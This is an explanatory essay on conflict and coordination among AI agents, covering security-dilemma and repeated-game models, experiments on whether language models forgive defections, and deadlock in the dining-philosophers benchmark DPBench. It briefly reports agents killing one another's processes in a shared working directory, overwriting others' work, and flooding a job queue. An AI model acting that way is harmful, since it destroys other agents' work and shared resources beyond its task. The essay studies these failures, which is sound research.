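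If the two numbers are swapped, so that m is 10 and d is 1, and C stays at 12, an agent attacks if its cost is below 10 − 9q. A higher risk of meeting an attacker therefore makes it more cautious. If every agent expected the others to be peaceful, 83 per cent would attack, but in equilibrium only 48 per cent do. An agent with a cost of 9.5 would attack a rival that it knew to be peaceful, but it holds back if there is an 8.3 per cent chance that the rival is hostile. In *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, Baliga (2023) calls this deterrence by fear. Its drawback is that agents already close to attacking grow bolder when they expect others to back off. More agents attack than in the first example, where a third armed, because the gain from a successful attack is ten times as large.

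Uncertainty about strength can also prevent attacks. Baliga and Sjöström consider a small country that doesn't know whether its powerful neighbour is greedy or afraid. A greedy neighbour attacks if the country is probably unarmed, and a frightened one attacks if it is probably armed. Suppose the greedy neighbour attacks when the chance that the country is armed is below 30 per cent, and the frightened one when it is above 60 per cent. A country that keeps the chance at 40 per cent and reveals nothing is safe from both. A conclusive inspection would provoke a greedy neighbour if it showed that the country was unarmed, and a frightened one if it showed that the country was armed.

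Whether an agent should reassure a rival or deter it depends on whether the rival is acting out of fear or ambition. Jervis warns that people who are alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened defender, as the British did with Hitler. An agent that apologises and removes its defences will calm a rival that attacked out of fear, but it invites another attack from a rival that wanted the whole machine.

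### Do language-model agents reason like this?

The model fits the agents that fought over a shared working directory fairly well. Their tasks didn't conflict, killing a neighbour freed resources (the gain m), and a killed agent presumably lost its work (the loss d). The model fits the three-language experiment less well. Each agent's instructions gave it a reason to replace the others' work no matter what the others did, so it resembles the model's hostile agents. The agents could also watch one another and respond, while the model's players choose once and at the same time.

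Agents that run on the same language model probably have similar dispositions, so a global game may describe them better than a model with independent costs. Such an agent can treat its own reluctance to attack as evidence that the other is reluctant too, but only if it knows it is facing a copy of itself.

Because of the multiplier, the large gap in truces between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 need not reflect an equally large gap in their willingness to attack. Lowering C from 12 to 10 reduces the average cost only from 6 to 5, but it raises the share of agents that arm from a third to all of them. The experiment can't show how large the gap in willingness is, because it didn't vary how likely the agents thought an attack was.

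Language-model agents may also attack without weighing any probabilities. Schelling described a version of the burglar story in which nobody calculates. The householder's fear makes him more likely to shoot, the burglar notices and becomes afraid too, and the danger rises on both sides. Suppose an agent attacks 8.3 per cent of the time when it sees no danger, and each extra percentage point of perceived danger adds 0.75 points to that rate. Two such agents facing each other end up attacking a third of the time, the same rate as the rational agents at C = 12.

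The remedies would differ, however. Backups give a calculating agent less to lose, and so less reason to attack, but they don't calm an agent that reacts to signs of danger without considering what it could lose. Training that halved the strength of that reaction would cut the attack rate from 33 to about 13 per cent, even if the agents still attacked 8.3 per cent of the time when they saw no danger.

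## How does one misread action turn into lasting hostility?

One misread action leads to lasting hostility when the agent that misread it retaliates, and the other agent, not knowing why, strikes back. Unlike when an agent attacks first out of fear, neither needs to have feared the other beforehand. Suppose that A and B share their server for months and play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Repetition can support cooperation, because an agent that defects today may lose its partner's cooperation tomorrow, but it also gives a mistake time to set off further retaliation.

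The mistake can be a slip or a misperception. In a slip, an agent does something it didn't intend, as when A's clean-up script kills one of B's processes. In a misperception, an agent acts as it intended but another agent misreads the action, as when B's process runs out of memory and B blames A. The difference matters because an agent can notice its own slip, but usually can't see that another agent has misjudged it.

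### One accident between two tit-for-tat players

Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won the tournament of strategies that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980. Suppose that A and B both play it, and that A defects by accident in round 3:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | C | D (slip) | C | D | C |
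| **B** | C | C | C | D | C | D |

In round 4, B copies A's defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 5, A copies B's defection, and B copies A's cooperation. From then on they take turns retaliating, and each averages 1.5 per round instead of 2. Only another mistake can end the alternation. If the agent due to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating in every round. An accidental defection by the agent due to cooperate makes both defect in every round, and each gets 1.

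Now suppose each intended move has a small chance, e, of coming out as its opposite. B's move in round 4 copies A's move in round 3, A's move in round 5 copies B's in round 4, and so on. These moves form one chain of copies, and the remaining moves form a separate chain. Within a chain, an error is as likely to turn cooperation into defection as the reverse, so in the long run half the moves in each chain are defections. Because the chains are independent, the agents spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. Their average payoff is (2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5, the same as if both chose by tossing a coin.

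Rarer errors only delay this result. The chance that an agent cooperates drops from 100 to 75 per cent in about 34 rounds if e is 1 per cent, and in about 350 rounds if e is 0.1 per cent. Language models may err much more often. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared models' moves in ten-round games with the closest standard strategy, and the mismatches implied error rates of 7.3 to 21.2 per cent per round. Some mismatches may have been deliberate moves that fit no standard strategy. But even with an error rate of 7.3 per cent, the chance that each of two tit-for-tat agents cooperates would drop to 75 per cent in four or five rounds.

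### What forgiveness costs

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability f. A slip then leads to an average of 1/f defections, including the slip itself, or two when f is 1/2. Forgiveness works equally well after a misperception, because it doesn't depend on who was at fault.

Too much forgiveness makes exploitation profitable. With the payoffs lettered as before, a partner that always defects gets T (here 3) whenever it is forgiven and P (here 1) otherwise. Its average must not exceed R (here 2), which means that f can be at most (R − P)/(T − P). A partner that defects only once gains T − R immediately. In the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − f, and then gets S (here 0) instead of R. To make this unprofitable, f can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). In a long game, the largest safe forgiveness rate is therefore

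f = min[(R − P)/(T − P), 1 − (T − R)/(R − S)].

With these payoffs, both terms equal 1/2. Much less forgiveness than that gives most of the benefit. If e is 1 per cent, forgiving a tenth of all defections raises the average payoff from 1.5 to about 1.92, and a permanent defector earns only 1.2 per round. Forgiving half of them raises the average to 1.98, but a permanent defector then earns 2, as much as an honest partner would. The forgiving player gets 0.5 against that defector, half of what plain tit-for-tat would earn.

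Contrite tit-for-tat avoids this drawback by distinguishing deserved retaliation from undeserved. An agent that has defected by accident cooperates in the next round and does not retaliate when the other agent does. After A's accidental defection in round 3, B defects in round 4, A does not retaliate, and both cooperate from round 5. A permanent defector gains no more than it would against plain tit-for-tat. In computer tournaments, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that contrition restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation, as long as the other players had also adapted to errors.

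Contrition fails after a misperception. Suppose A cooperates in round 3, but B thinks A defected. B retaliates in round 4 and considers this justified. A knows of no offence, so it considers its own retaliation in round 5 justified too. To B, this looks like a second unprovoked attack. The two agents end up taking turns retaliating, as plain tit-for-tat players do, because each has a different record of who started it.

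Win-stay, lose-shift, which Nowak and Sigmund (1993) proposed as an improvement on tit-for-tat, doesn't require an agent to judge who is to blame. An agent repeats its last move if it earned 2 or 3, and changes it if it earned 0 or 1. When A defects by mistake in round 3, it earns 3 and defects again in round 4, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both earn 1 in round 4, so both switch back to cooperation in round 5. A misperception delays the return to cooperation by one more round, because the agent that misread the move must defect first.

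The strategy is weak against exploiters. Against an agent that always defects, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so its payoff averages 0.5 while the defector's averages 2. It can also exploit others. If it defects by mistake against a partner that never retaliates, it profits and keeps defecting. Wu and Axelrod concluded that the strategy wasn't robust.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

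The players of these strategies follow fixed rules, but real agents may also change their minds about what kind of opponent they face. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that can then cause conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do. Misperception is imperfect observation of its actions. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived, or how much it now trusts you. In the server example, B's mistake about the crashed process is a misperception, and A's failure to realise that B blames A is a misunderstanding.

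In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, two players meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. Two peaceful players are in a stag hunt, while a hostile player always attacks. The player that moves second may mistake a peaceful move for an attack, but never the reverse. Each player cares only about the current round, an assumption that keeps the model simple.

Suppose each side gets 1 from peace, 0 from mutual conflict, 0.5 from attacking a peaceful opponent and −1 from being attacked while peaceful. Suppose also that 10 per cent of players are hostile and that the second player misreads 5 per cent of peaceful moves. A peaceful first move is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the second player is peaceful and reads the move correctly. This condition holds as long as the chance that the second player is hostile is at most 47 per cent.

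Let A and B both be peaceful, and let B misread A's first move:

1. B now puts the chance that A is hostile at 69 per cent instead of 10, and responds with an attack.
2. In round 2, B moves first and attacks again. A can't tell whether B is hostile, whether B misread A's first move, or whether A has just misread B's. A's estimate that B is hostile rises to 53 per cent, which is above the limit.
3. In round 3, A moves first and attacks. B would expect this from a hostile player and from a peaceful one that had come under attack, so it learns nothing new.

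With these numbers, one in twenty pairs of peaceful players falls into this conflict trap after the first move, and neither player ever offers peace again.

B's mistake can lead to lasting hostility only because A cannot see how B read its move. If A could, it would know why B attacked in round 2, would not become more suspicious, and would make another peaceful move in round 3. B would have a 95 per cent chance of reading that move correctly, and if it did, it would know that A was peaceful, since hostile players never make such moves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful players are certain to reach lasting peace when they can see each other's misperceptions.

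This is a reason for software agents to record why they act. If B writes in a shared log that it is blocking A's account because A killed B's process, A can look into the accusation instead of guessing at B's motive. A still has to decide whether to believe the entry.

### Why conflicts end and start again

In a third version of the model, players remember only the other side's most recent opening move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this version to represent groups whose members inherit a conflict without knowing how it began. They compare the result with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851 and signed a power-sharing agreement in 1957.

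Short memory turns the permanent trap into a cycle. If a single misreading starts a conflict that continues from round to round, then the longer the two sides have been interacting, the more chances they have had to fall into conflict by accident. Being in conflict therefore says less and less about whether the other side is hostile. If h is the share of hostile players and e the rate of misreading, a player that sees an attack in round n puts the chance that the other is hostile at

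h / [h + (1 − h)(1 − (1 − e)ⁿ)].

With h at 10 per cent and e at 5 per cent, this is 69 per cent in round 1, 53 per cent in round 2 and 44 per cent in round 3. The last figure is below the limit of 47 per cent, so the next player to move first offers peace whatever it has just seen. The count then starts again, and so does the risk of another misreading. With the same payoffs and the same share of hostile players, rarer misreadings have the following effect on two peaceful players:

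| Misreading rate | Rounds from one peace offer to the next | Share of rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 9.7% |
| 1% | 12 | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 118 | 5.7% |

The misreading rate drops to a fiftieth of its original value, but the share of rounds with an attack falls by less than half. When misreadings are rarer, players take an apparent attack as stronger evidence of hostility and wait longer before risking another offer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that conflict disappears only if mistrust falls towards zero as well. Better monitoring tools alone may therefore make feuds between agents rarer but longer.

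Conflicts end and restart whether or not players can count rounds, but the intervals are regular only if they can. An AI agent that begins each session with only brief notes from the last one has a similarly short memory. But to escape a conflict this way, it would have to reason that the conflict it inherited may have started by accident.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) extends an earlier version of this model by letting one side pay to send a private message of reassurance. Hostile players also send the message if it costs too little, and nobody sends it if it costs too much. At intermediate costs, the message makes conflicts less likely to start but does not shorten them. In this version, a conflict between peaceful groups ends only when someone mistakes an attack for a peaceful move, which takes 20 encounters on average at an error rate of 5 per cent.

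If news of a successful attempt at reconciliation leaks, both groups may settle into permanent peace, but news of a failed attempt can leave them in permanent distrust. This is compatible with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, where openness helps because players learn that a peaceful move was misread, which excuses the retaliation. News of a failed reconciliation comes with no such excuse.

### Do language models forgive a defection?

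The best-known experiment on this question is in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), which had language models play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points and mutual defection 5. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 0. One opponent was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After that first defection, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. The researchers changed the labels, the order of the options, the cover story and the length of the game, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all versions. It also defected throughout when told in advance that the other player would defect only once.

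This last result suggests that GPT-4 was not just holding a grudge. The program never retaliated, so GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting in all nine remaining rounds, while cooperating would have earned it 72. An agent trying to maximize its points would therefore have made the same choices as an unforgiving one.

When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again. This happened in round 3, according to the first version of the paper, which has the same title (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). Defecting would still have earned GPT-4 more points against this opponent, so the information changed how it responded to a defection without changing its incentives. People also forgive more readily when they know that others can make mistakes.

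*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found more forgiving behaviour in two of the three models it tested. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and repeated each game 100 times. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 seldom retaliated when the opponent defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 was much harsher, cooperating less than 30 per cent of the time unless the opponent always cooperated.

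The two studies disagree partly because their main findings concern different models. Llama 3 and GPT-4 both behaved much like grim trigger, a strategy that never cooperates again after one defection. The opponents also differed. Akata's program defected once, at the very start, before GPT-4 had seen it cooperate. Fontana's opponents defected occasionally between long runs of cooperation, which gave a model many chances to return to cooperation. Fontana and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for using games too short for models to recognise an opponent's pattern, but length doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Akata and colleagues later tried longer games too.

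Some apparent forgiveness may come from failing to keep track of past moves. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 switched to defection within 5 to 10 rounds. But when its prompt included the whole history of the game instead of just the last ten rounds, it gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. Fontana and colleagues suggest that a bias towards cooperation and difficulty using long prompts may explain this. Forgiveness also had no strategic value in their games, because forgiving an opponent that moves at random doesn't make it more likely to cooperate.

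### What newer models would do after a slip

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described each possible outcome of the previous round to the model and asked for its next move, 50 times per outcome. This makes accidents easier to study because researchers don't have to wait for a defection to happen. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. The table gives their cooperation rates after the other three outcomes. The last column is calculated from these rates, assuming that two copies of a model play each other, consider only the last round and make no further mistakes.

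| Model | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After mutual defection | What one slip leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | Endless alternation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | Peace after 9.5 rounds on average |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | Permanent mutual defection |
| GPT-5 | Near 0% | 54% | Near 100% | Peace after about 3 rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | Peace after about 4 rounds |

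After a single slip, two copies of Claude would retaliate in turn, just as tit-for-tat players do. Claude's strategy, called Forgiver in the literature, makes peace only after both sides defect in the same round, which a single slip never leads to. Two copies of GPT-5 would recover faster because they are slower to make amends. About half the time, a copy that has exploited its partner defects again, so both defect in the same round and then make peace.

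These strategies are sensitive to instructions and memory. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defected. When they described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude defected even after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that. *The Memory Curse* (2026) argues more generally that language-model agents cooperate less when they can recall more of the past. But three models that answered without written reasoning cooperated in nearly every round of a prisoner's dilemma, whether they saw none of the previous rounds or 80. Their longer histories therefore contained almost no defections to retaliate against.

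In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. They told two copies of a model how the previous round had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, and then asked both for their next move. A one-sided defection was harder to repair than a mutual one. After mutual defection, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents almost always cooperated. After a one-sided defection, GPT-5.5 offenders that had apologised cooperated 96 per cent of the time, but their victims did so only 66 per cent of the time. With Gemini, the figures were 99 and 46 per cent. When the offender cooperates and the victim defects, the two are in the same position as A and B in round 4 of their feud.

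Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 often apologised to one another in the fight over the shared backend. After a one-sided defection, the model cooperated in 73 per cent of cases if it had apologised and in 41 per cent if it hadn't. The agents chose whether to apologise, so an apology may only have been a sign that the agent already meant to cooperate. Mistral Large 3 cooperated in just 48 per cent of cases after a one-sided defection for which it had apologised, and its victims cooperated in 21 per cent.

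In a second experiment, agents could add compensation to an apology by taking on part of the other agent's penalty. After a one-sided defection, GPT-5.5 and Gemini pairs returned to mutual cooperation when the apology came with compensation, but Claude and Mistral pairs did not. Compensation resembles contrite tit-for-tat, in which the offender also accepts a loss for its defection. However, the agents could treat this loss as inconsequential, because the experiment ended after the next move and the adjusted penalties had no effect.

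Ufeoshi and colleagues told the offender that it had chosen to defect, so neither agent had reason to suspect an accident. GPT-4's change of behaviour in Akata's experiment suggests that victims might have forgiven more often if they had known the other agent could make mistakes.

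## How do agents get stuck waiting for one another?

Agents get stuck when each holds something another needs and won't release it until it has everything it needs itself. This is called a deadlock, and it can happen even when the agents trust one another completely. Computer scientists have studied deadlocks since the 1960s because ordinary programs that share files and devices also run into them.

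### The dining philosophers

The standard illustration is a puzzle that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, can pick up only one at a time, and can't take a fork from a neighbour. After eating, the philosopher puts both forks back.

Suppose every philosopher follows the same rule: take the left fork, wait for the right fork, eat, and put both down. If all five get hungry at the same moment, this happens:

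1. Each philosopher sees a free fork on the left and picks it up.
2. Each turns to the right. Every right-hand fork is also a neighbour's left-hand fork, so it has gone.
3. Each waits for a neighbour to finish eating, but nobody has been able to start.

Two philosophers who aren't neighbours could have eaten at the same time, and all five could have eaten in three sittings. The rule doesn't always fail. If one philosopher gets hungry a little earlier and takes both forks, the others only have to wait a while. A program with this fault can therefore run for a long time before it gets stuck.

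### Four conditions for deadlock

In 1971, Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, listed four conditions that all hold in a deadlock. Removing any one of them is enough to prevent it:

| Condition | At the table | How to remove it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual exclusion** | Two philosophers can't use one fork at once | Let agents share the resource | Unsafe if an agent is changing a shared file |
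| **Hold and wait** | Each keeps one fork while waiting for another | Make agents request everything at once | Resources may sit unused for long periods |
| **No preemption** | Nobody can take a fork by force | Make an agent that is refused a resource give up those it has | Practical only if agents can save and resume their work |
| **Circular wait** | Each waits for the next philosopher round the table | Number the resources and make agents request them in order | The order may not suit the work |

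The first three conditions are rules of the system, while a circular wait is a state that agents may or may not reach. Course notes from the University of Illinois therefore describe deadlock as possible under these rules, and add that an operating system may break a cycle by preempting some of the processes.

A system can also let deadlocks happen and then repair them. Coffman and colleagues describe a program that records which task holds each resource and which task has requested it. If there is only one resource of each kind, tasks that form a closed loop in this record are deadlocked. The system can then abort them one at a time until the rest can continue, or work out which resources to take away with the least disruption.

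When AI agents deadlock, it matters who aborts a process. An operating system that stops a process applies a rule that everyone can know in advance. An agent that kills another's process to free a locked file also breaks the deadlock, but the other agent may mistake this for an attack and retaliate.

### Livelock, starvation and polite standoffs

Agents can fail to make progress in other ways that look like deadlock from outside:

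| Failure | What the agents do | Who makes progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Deadlock** | Hold one resource while waiting for another | Nobody in the circle |
| **Livelock** | Keep acting, but undo their own moves | Nobody |
| **Starvation** | Some repeatedly get in ahead of others | Everyone except the agents that miss out |
| **Polite standoff** | Hold nothing and wait for others to go first | Nobody |

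The philosophers can turn a deadlock into a livelock by putting the left fork back whenever the right one is taken. If they move in step, all five keep picking up a fork and putting it down for ever. A philosopher starves if the neighbours on either side take turns eating, so that the two forks are never free at the same time. In a polite standoff, all the forks lie on the table, and any one agent could end the wait by reaching for them. A program that looks for loops of held resources would find the deadlock but miss the livelock, the starvation and the polite standoff.

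### Why identical agents fail together

Suppose the philosophers in the puzzle all start in the same state and follow the same rule, without using randomness, a central coordinator or shared memory. Lehmann and Rabin (1981) proved in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* that no such rule can guarantee that any of them will eventually eat.

To see why, suppose the philosophers take turns around the table, each taking one small step, such as checking a single fork and picking it up if it is free. They all start in the same state, so after each full round they have all made the same move and are again in the same state as one another. If one philosopher ended a round holding two forks, all of them would, and there aren't enough forks for that. So nobody ever eats, whatever the rule is. Taking turns doesn't help, because each step reveals too little for a philosopher to notice any difference from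 the others.

Designers therefore have to give up one of the other properties. They can add a coordinator to decide who eats, or they can number the forks so that the philosophers follow different rules. Suppose the forks are numbered 1 to 5, and everyone must take the lower-numbered fork first. Four philosophers then reach for forks 1, 2, 3 and 4 on their left. The fifth sits between forks 5 and 1 and has to reach to the right for fork 1. The first and fifth philosophers can't both have fork 1, so one of them holds nothing. If that is the fifth, fork 5 stays on the table, and the fourth can pick it up and eat.

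Dijkstra gave a general argument for this rule. In a circular wait, every agent would hold one resource and wait for another with a higher number. The numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and still return to where they started, which is impossible. He still called the solution "so ugly" because the numbering is arbitrary.

Lehmann and Rabin's own solution keeps the philosophers identical but lets them toss coins. A hungry philosopher picks left or right at random, waits for that fork and takes it. If the other fork is free, the philosopher takes it and eats; otherwise, the philosopher puts the first fork back and tosses again. Sooner or later, two neighbours make different choices and one of them gets to eat. Lehmann and Rabin prove that the probability of deadlock is zero even if an adversary decides who moves next and knows the results of all past tosses, although a particular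 philosopher can still starve.

Designers can also calculate a limit on the wait for somebody to eat. PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers* cites a proof by Lynch, Saias and Segala, which assumes that a hungry philosopher never waits more than one unit of time for a chance to move. The proof shows that whenever someone is hungry, there is at least a 1 in 8 chance that someone starts eating within 13 units. If nobody does, the same guarantee applies to the next 13 units, so the chance that nobody has eaten after 455 units is below 1 per cent. This is a worst-case bound, and usually somebody would eat much sooner.

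These guarantees depend on how the philosophers and forks are arranged. *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (Herescu and Palamidessi, 2001) showed that Lehmann and Rabin's algorithms fail for some arrangements other than a ring, and proposed an algorithm based on random priorities. Software agents seldom share resources in a ring, so a rule that works at the round table may fail on a real server.

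### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested how language models handle the dining philosophers puzzle. Each agent could see whether its two forks were free and what it was holding. It could take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it held, or wait. The standard prompt asked the agents to avoid deadlock, get the group as many meals as possible and share them fairly, so they had no conflicting goals. If two agents reached for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent got it.

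In simultaneous play, all the agents chose at once, while in sequential play they moved one at a time and could see the effect of earlier moves. An episode ended after 30 timesteps, or as soon as the benchmark recorded a deadlock. The table gives the results for five agents that couldn't send messages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The first three models played 20 episodes in each mode, and the others played 30.

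| Player | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential | Meals per timestep, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) | 0.146 |
| Random moves | 13.3% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) | 0.303 |

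In simultaneous play, agents that moved at random got stuck less often than any of the models, although chance could explain the difference from GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok served nearly 50% more meals per timestep than the random agents. That measure is flawed because it only covers the time before an episode ends. Grok scored nearly the same as GPT-5.2 despite getting stuck almost three times as often.

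Hasan and BusiReddyGari blame the deadlocks on convergent reasoning, in which agents separately work out the same plan and carry it out at once. In one episode with three copies of GPT-5.2, all three reached for the fork on their right at the same time. Two gave the same reason: "I'll follow a consistent order and pick up my right fork first." The classical remedy also uses a consistent order, but it numbers the forks, so that one agent reaches the other way. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95 per cent of episodes with three agents.

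Sequential play is easier because an agent can see both of its forks before it moves, which Lehmann and Rabin's philosophers can't do in a single step. Suppose every agent takes its left fork only if both forks are free, and takes the right one later when it can. The first four agents each take their left fork. The fifth sees that its right fork is taken, so it waits. Its left fork stays free, so the fourth agent can take it and eat. In simultaneous play, the same rule causes deadlock immediately, because all five agents see two free forks and take the left one.

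Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60 per cent of sequential episodes. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to a strong tendency to wait, which they also see in Grok, rather than to weaker reasoning. The benchmark records a deadlock only when every agent holds a fork, so the deadlocks must come from agents that hold one fork and wait when they could take the other. In the example above, if the fourth agent waits instead of taking the free fork, the fifth may pick it up, and then every agent is stuck.

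Agents may also have had fewer chances to get stuck in sequential episodes. The random players' meals per timestep fell to about a sixth, from 0.303 to 0.048, which suggests that a timestep covered one agent's move instead of all five agents' moves. If so, each agent had only six moves in an episode.

### What kept Gemini's agents from getting stuck

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the prompt, the agents' memory and the opportunities to talk. They ran these tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five agents in simultaneous play:

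| Version | Deadlock | Meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 90% | 0.146 |
| Rules of the game only, no stated goal | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last three timesteps | 85% | 0.146 |
| Memory of the last five timesteps | 90% | 0.272 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of discussion before each move | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of discussion before each move | 5% | 0.532 |
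| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.585 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0.275 |
| Odd-numbered agents start on the left, even-numbered on the right | 0% | 0.733 |

The one-round and three-round versions differed in when agents sent messages as well as in how many rounds they had. In the one-round version, agents sent messages together with their moves, so a neighbour read about a plan only after the agent had carried it out. In the longer versions, agents talked before anyone moved. The better results with three rounds therefore don't prove that agents need more discussion. A single round before each move might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

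Late messages didn't help the other models much either. Deadlocks rose from 76.7 to 93.3 per cent with Llama, from 55 to 60 per cent with Claude and from 25 to 65 per cent with GPT-5.2, but fell from 70 to 60 per cent with Grok. The GPT-5.2 agents' moves matched their stated intentions only 29 per cent of the time. These agents had no reason to deceive one another, so whether a message is believable is a separate problem.

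The advice to wait sometimes prevented every deadlock, but Gemini's agents then served fewer meals than random players, because they avoided getting stuck partly by not eating.

The odd-and-even rule served the most meals. It prevents deadlock because agents 0 and 1 both reach first for the fork between them, so one of them gets no fork and the five can't all be holding one fork while waiting for another. But the rule starves agents 1 and 3, which lose every tie to a lower-numbered neighbour and, under the prompt's instructions, must wait when their first fork is taken. Following the rules through 30 timesteps gives ten meals for agent 2, six each for agents 0 and 4, and none for agents 1 and 3. This matches the paper's figures of 0.733 meals per timestep and a fairness score of 0.409, where equal shares would score 1. A tie rule that favoured whichever agent had waited longest would address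 the starvation.

### Does the protocol matter more than the model?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the models' capability, decides whether agents coordinate. Gemini's results partly support this. Depending on its instructions, the same model deadlocked in every episode or in none, so its capability didn't set a fixed limit on how well it coordinated.

But the models differed widely under the same protocol. The intervals for GPT-5.2 and Gemini in simultaneous play don't overlap, and in sequential play the rates ran from 0 to 60 per cent. Some of the successful protocols also depend on the agent's ability. Advice to predict its neighbours' moves helps an agent only if it can anticipate them, whereas it can use the odd-and-even rule just by following instructions.

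The researchers tried the remedies only on Gemini, so nobody knows yet whether they work on the other models. Advice to wait more often might hurt Claude, which already waited too much in sequential play. The samples are also small, and finding no deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent. Still, the results show that a suitable protocol can be enough for a model that can follow it.

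The number of agents matters too, even when neither the protocol nor the model changes. With ten agents instead of five, deadlocks fell from 90 to 10 per cent for Gemini and from 76.7 to 16.7 per cent for Llama. But they also fell from 13.3 per cent to zero for random players, which had deadlocked about 60 per cent of the time in groups of three. The reason is that a group of any size is stuck in only two arrangements: everyone holds the left fork, or everyone holds the right. If the agents choose independently, the chance that all of them reach for the same side on the first move is:

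| Chance that each agent reaches left | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Larger groups get stuck less often, even if no agent coordinates any better, as long as the agents differ a little in how they behave. Doubling the number of Gemini's agents would not have helped if they had all followed one fixed rule, so convergent reasoning must be a tendency and only part of the explanation.

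### Were the agents really deadlocked?

The benchmark records a deadlock and ends the episode as soon as every agent holds exactly one fork. But the agents can release their forks, so this state is a true deadlock only if none of them ever would. Because the episode ends there, the experiment can't show whether any agent would have released its fork.

The label "deadlock" is almost certainly wrong for the random players. If each chooses among the four actions with equal probability, the chance that at least one of five releases its fork in the next timestep is 1 − (3/4)⁵, or about 76 per cent, so most of their "deadlocks" would have ended within a step or two.

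Language models might have escaped the deadlock too, or they might have kept holding their forks. Similar agents could also all release their forks together and then all pick them up again, which would turn the deadlock into a livelock. The reported rates therefore measure how often agents became blocked, and are an upper limit on how often they would have stayed blocked. Researchers could measure how often groups recover by letting the episodes continue and counting how many groups ate again.

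### When many agents make the same choice

Similar agents also get in one another's way outside the puzzle by making the same choices. In an early version of an experiment by Anthropic, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a shared game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, the researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half built either ray tracers (programs that draw realistic images) or compilers that can compile themselves. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

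Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it and the information in their context. If these are the same and one agent makes a mistake, many others are likely to make it too. The company expects more variety in ordinary use, but it thinks agents facing the same situation will still behave more alike than people would.

Its most extreme example involved a queue for jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This wasn't a deadlock, because some jobs got through.

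The flooded queue is also weaker evidence that agents choose alike than the branch names are. When others flood a queue, an agent that asks less often may never get a slot, so even very different agents would have a reason to flood it too. Making the agents more varied would then do little good, but limiting how often each agent may ask would remove the advantage of asking faster.

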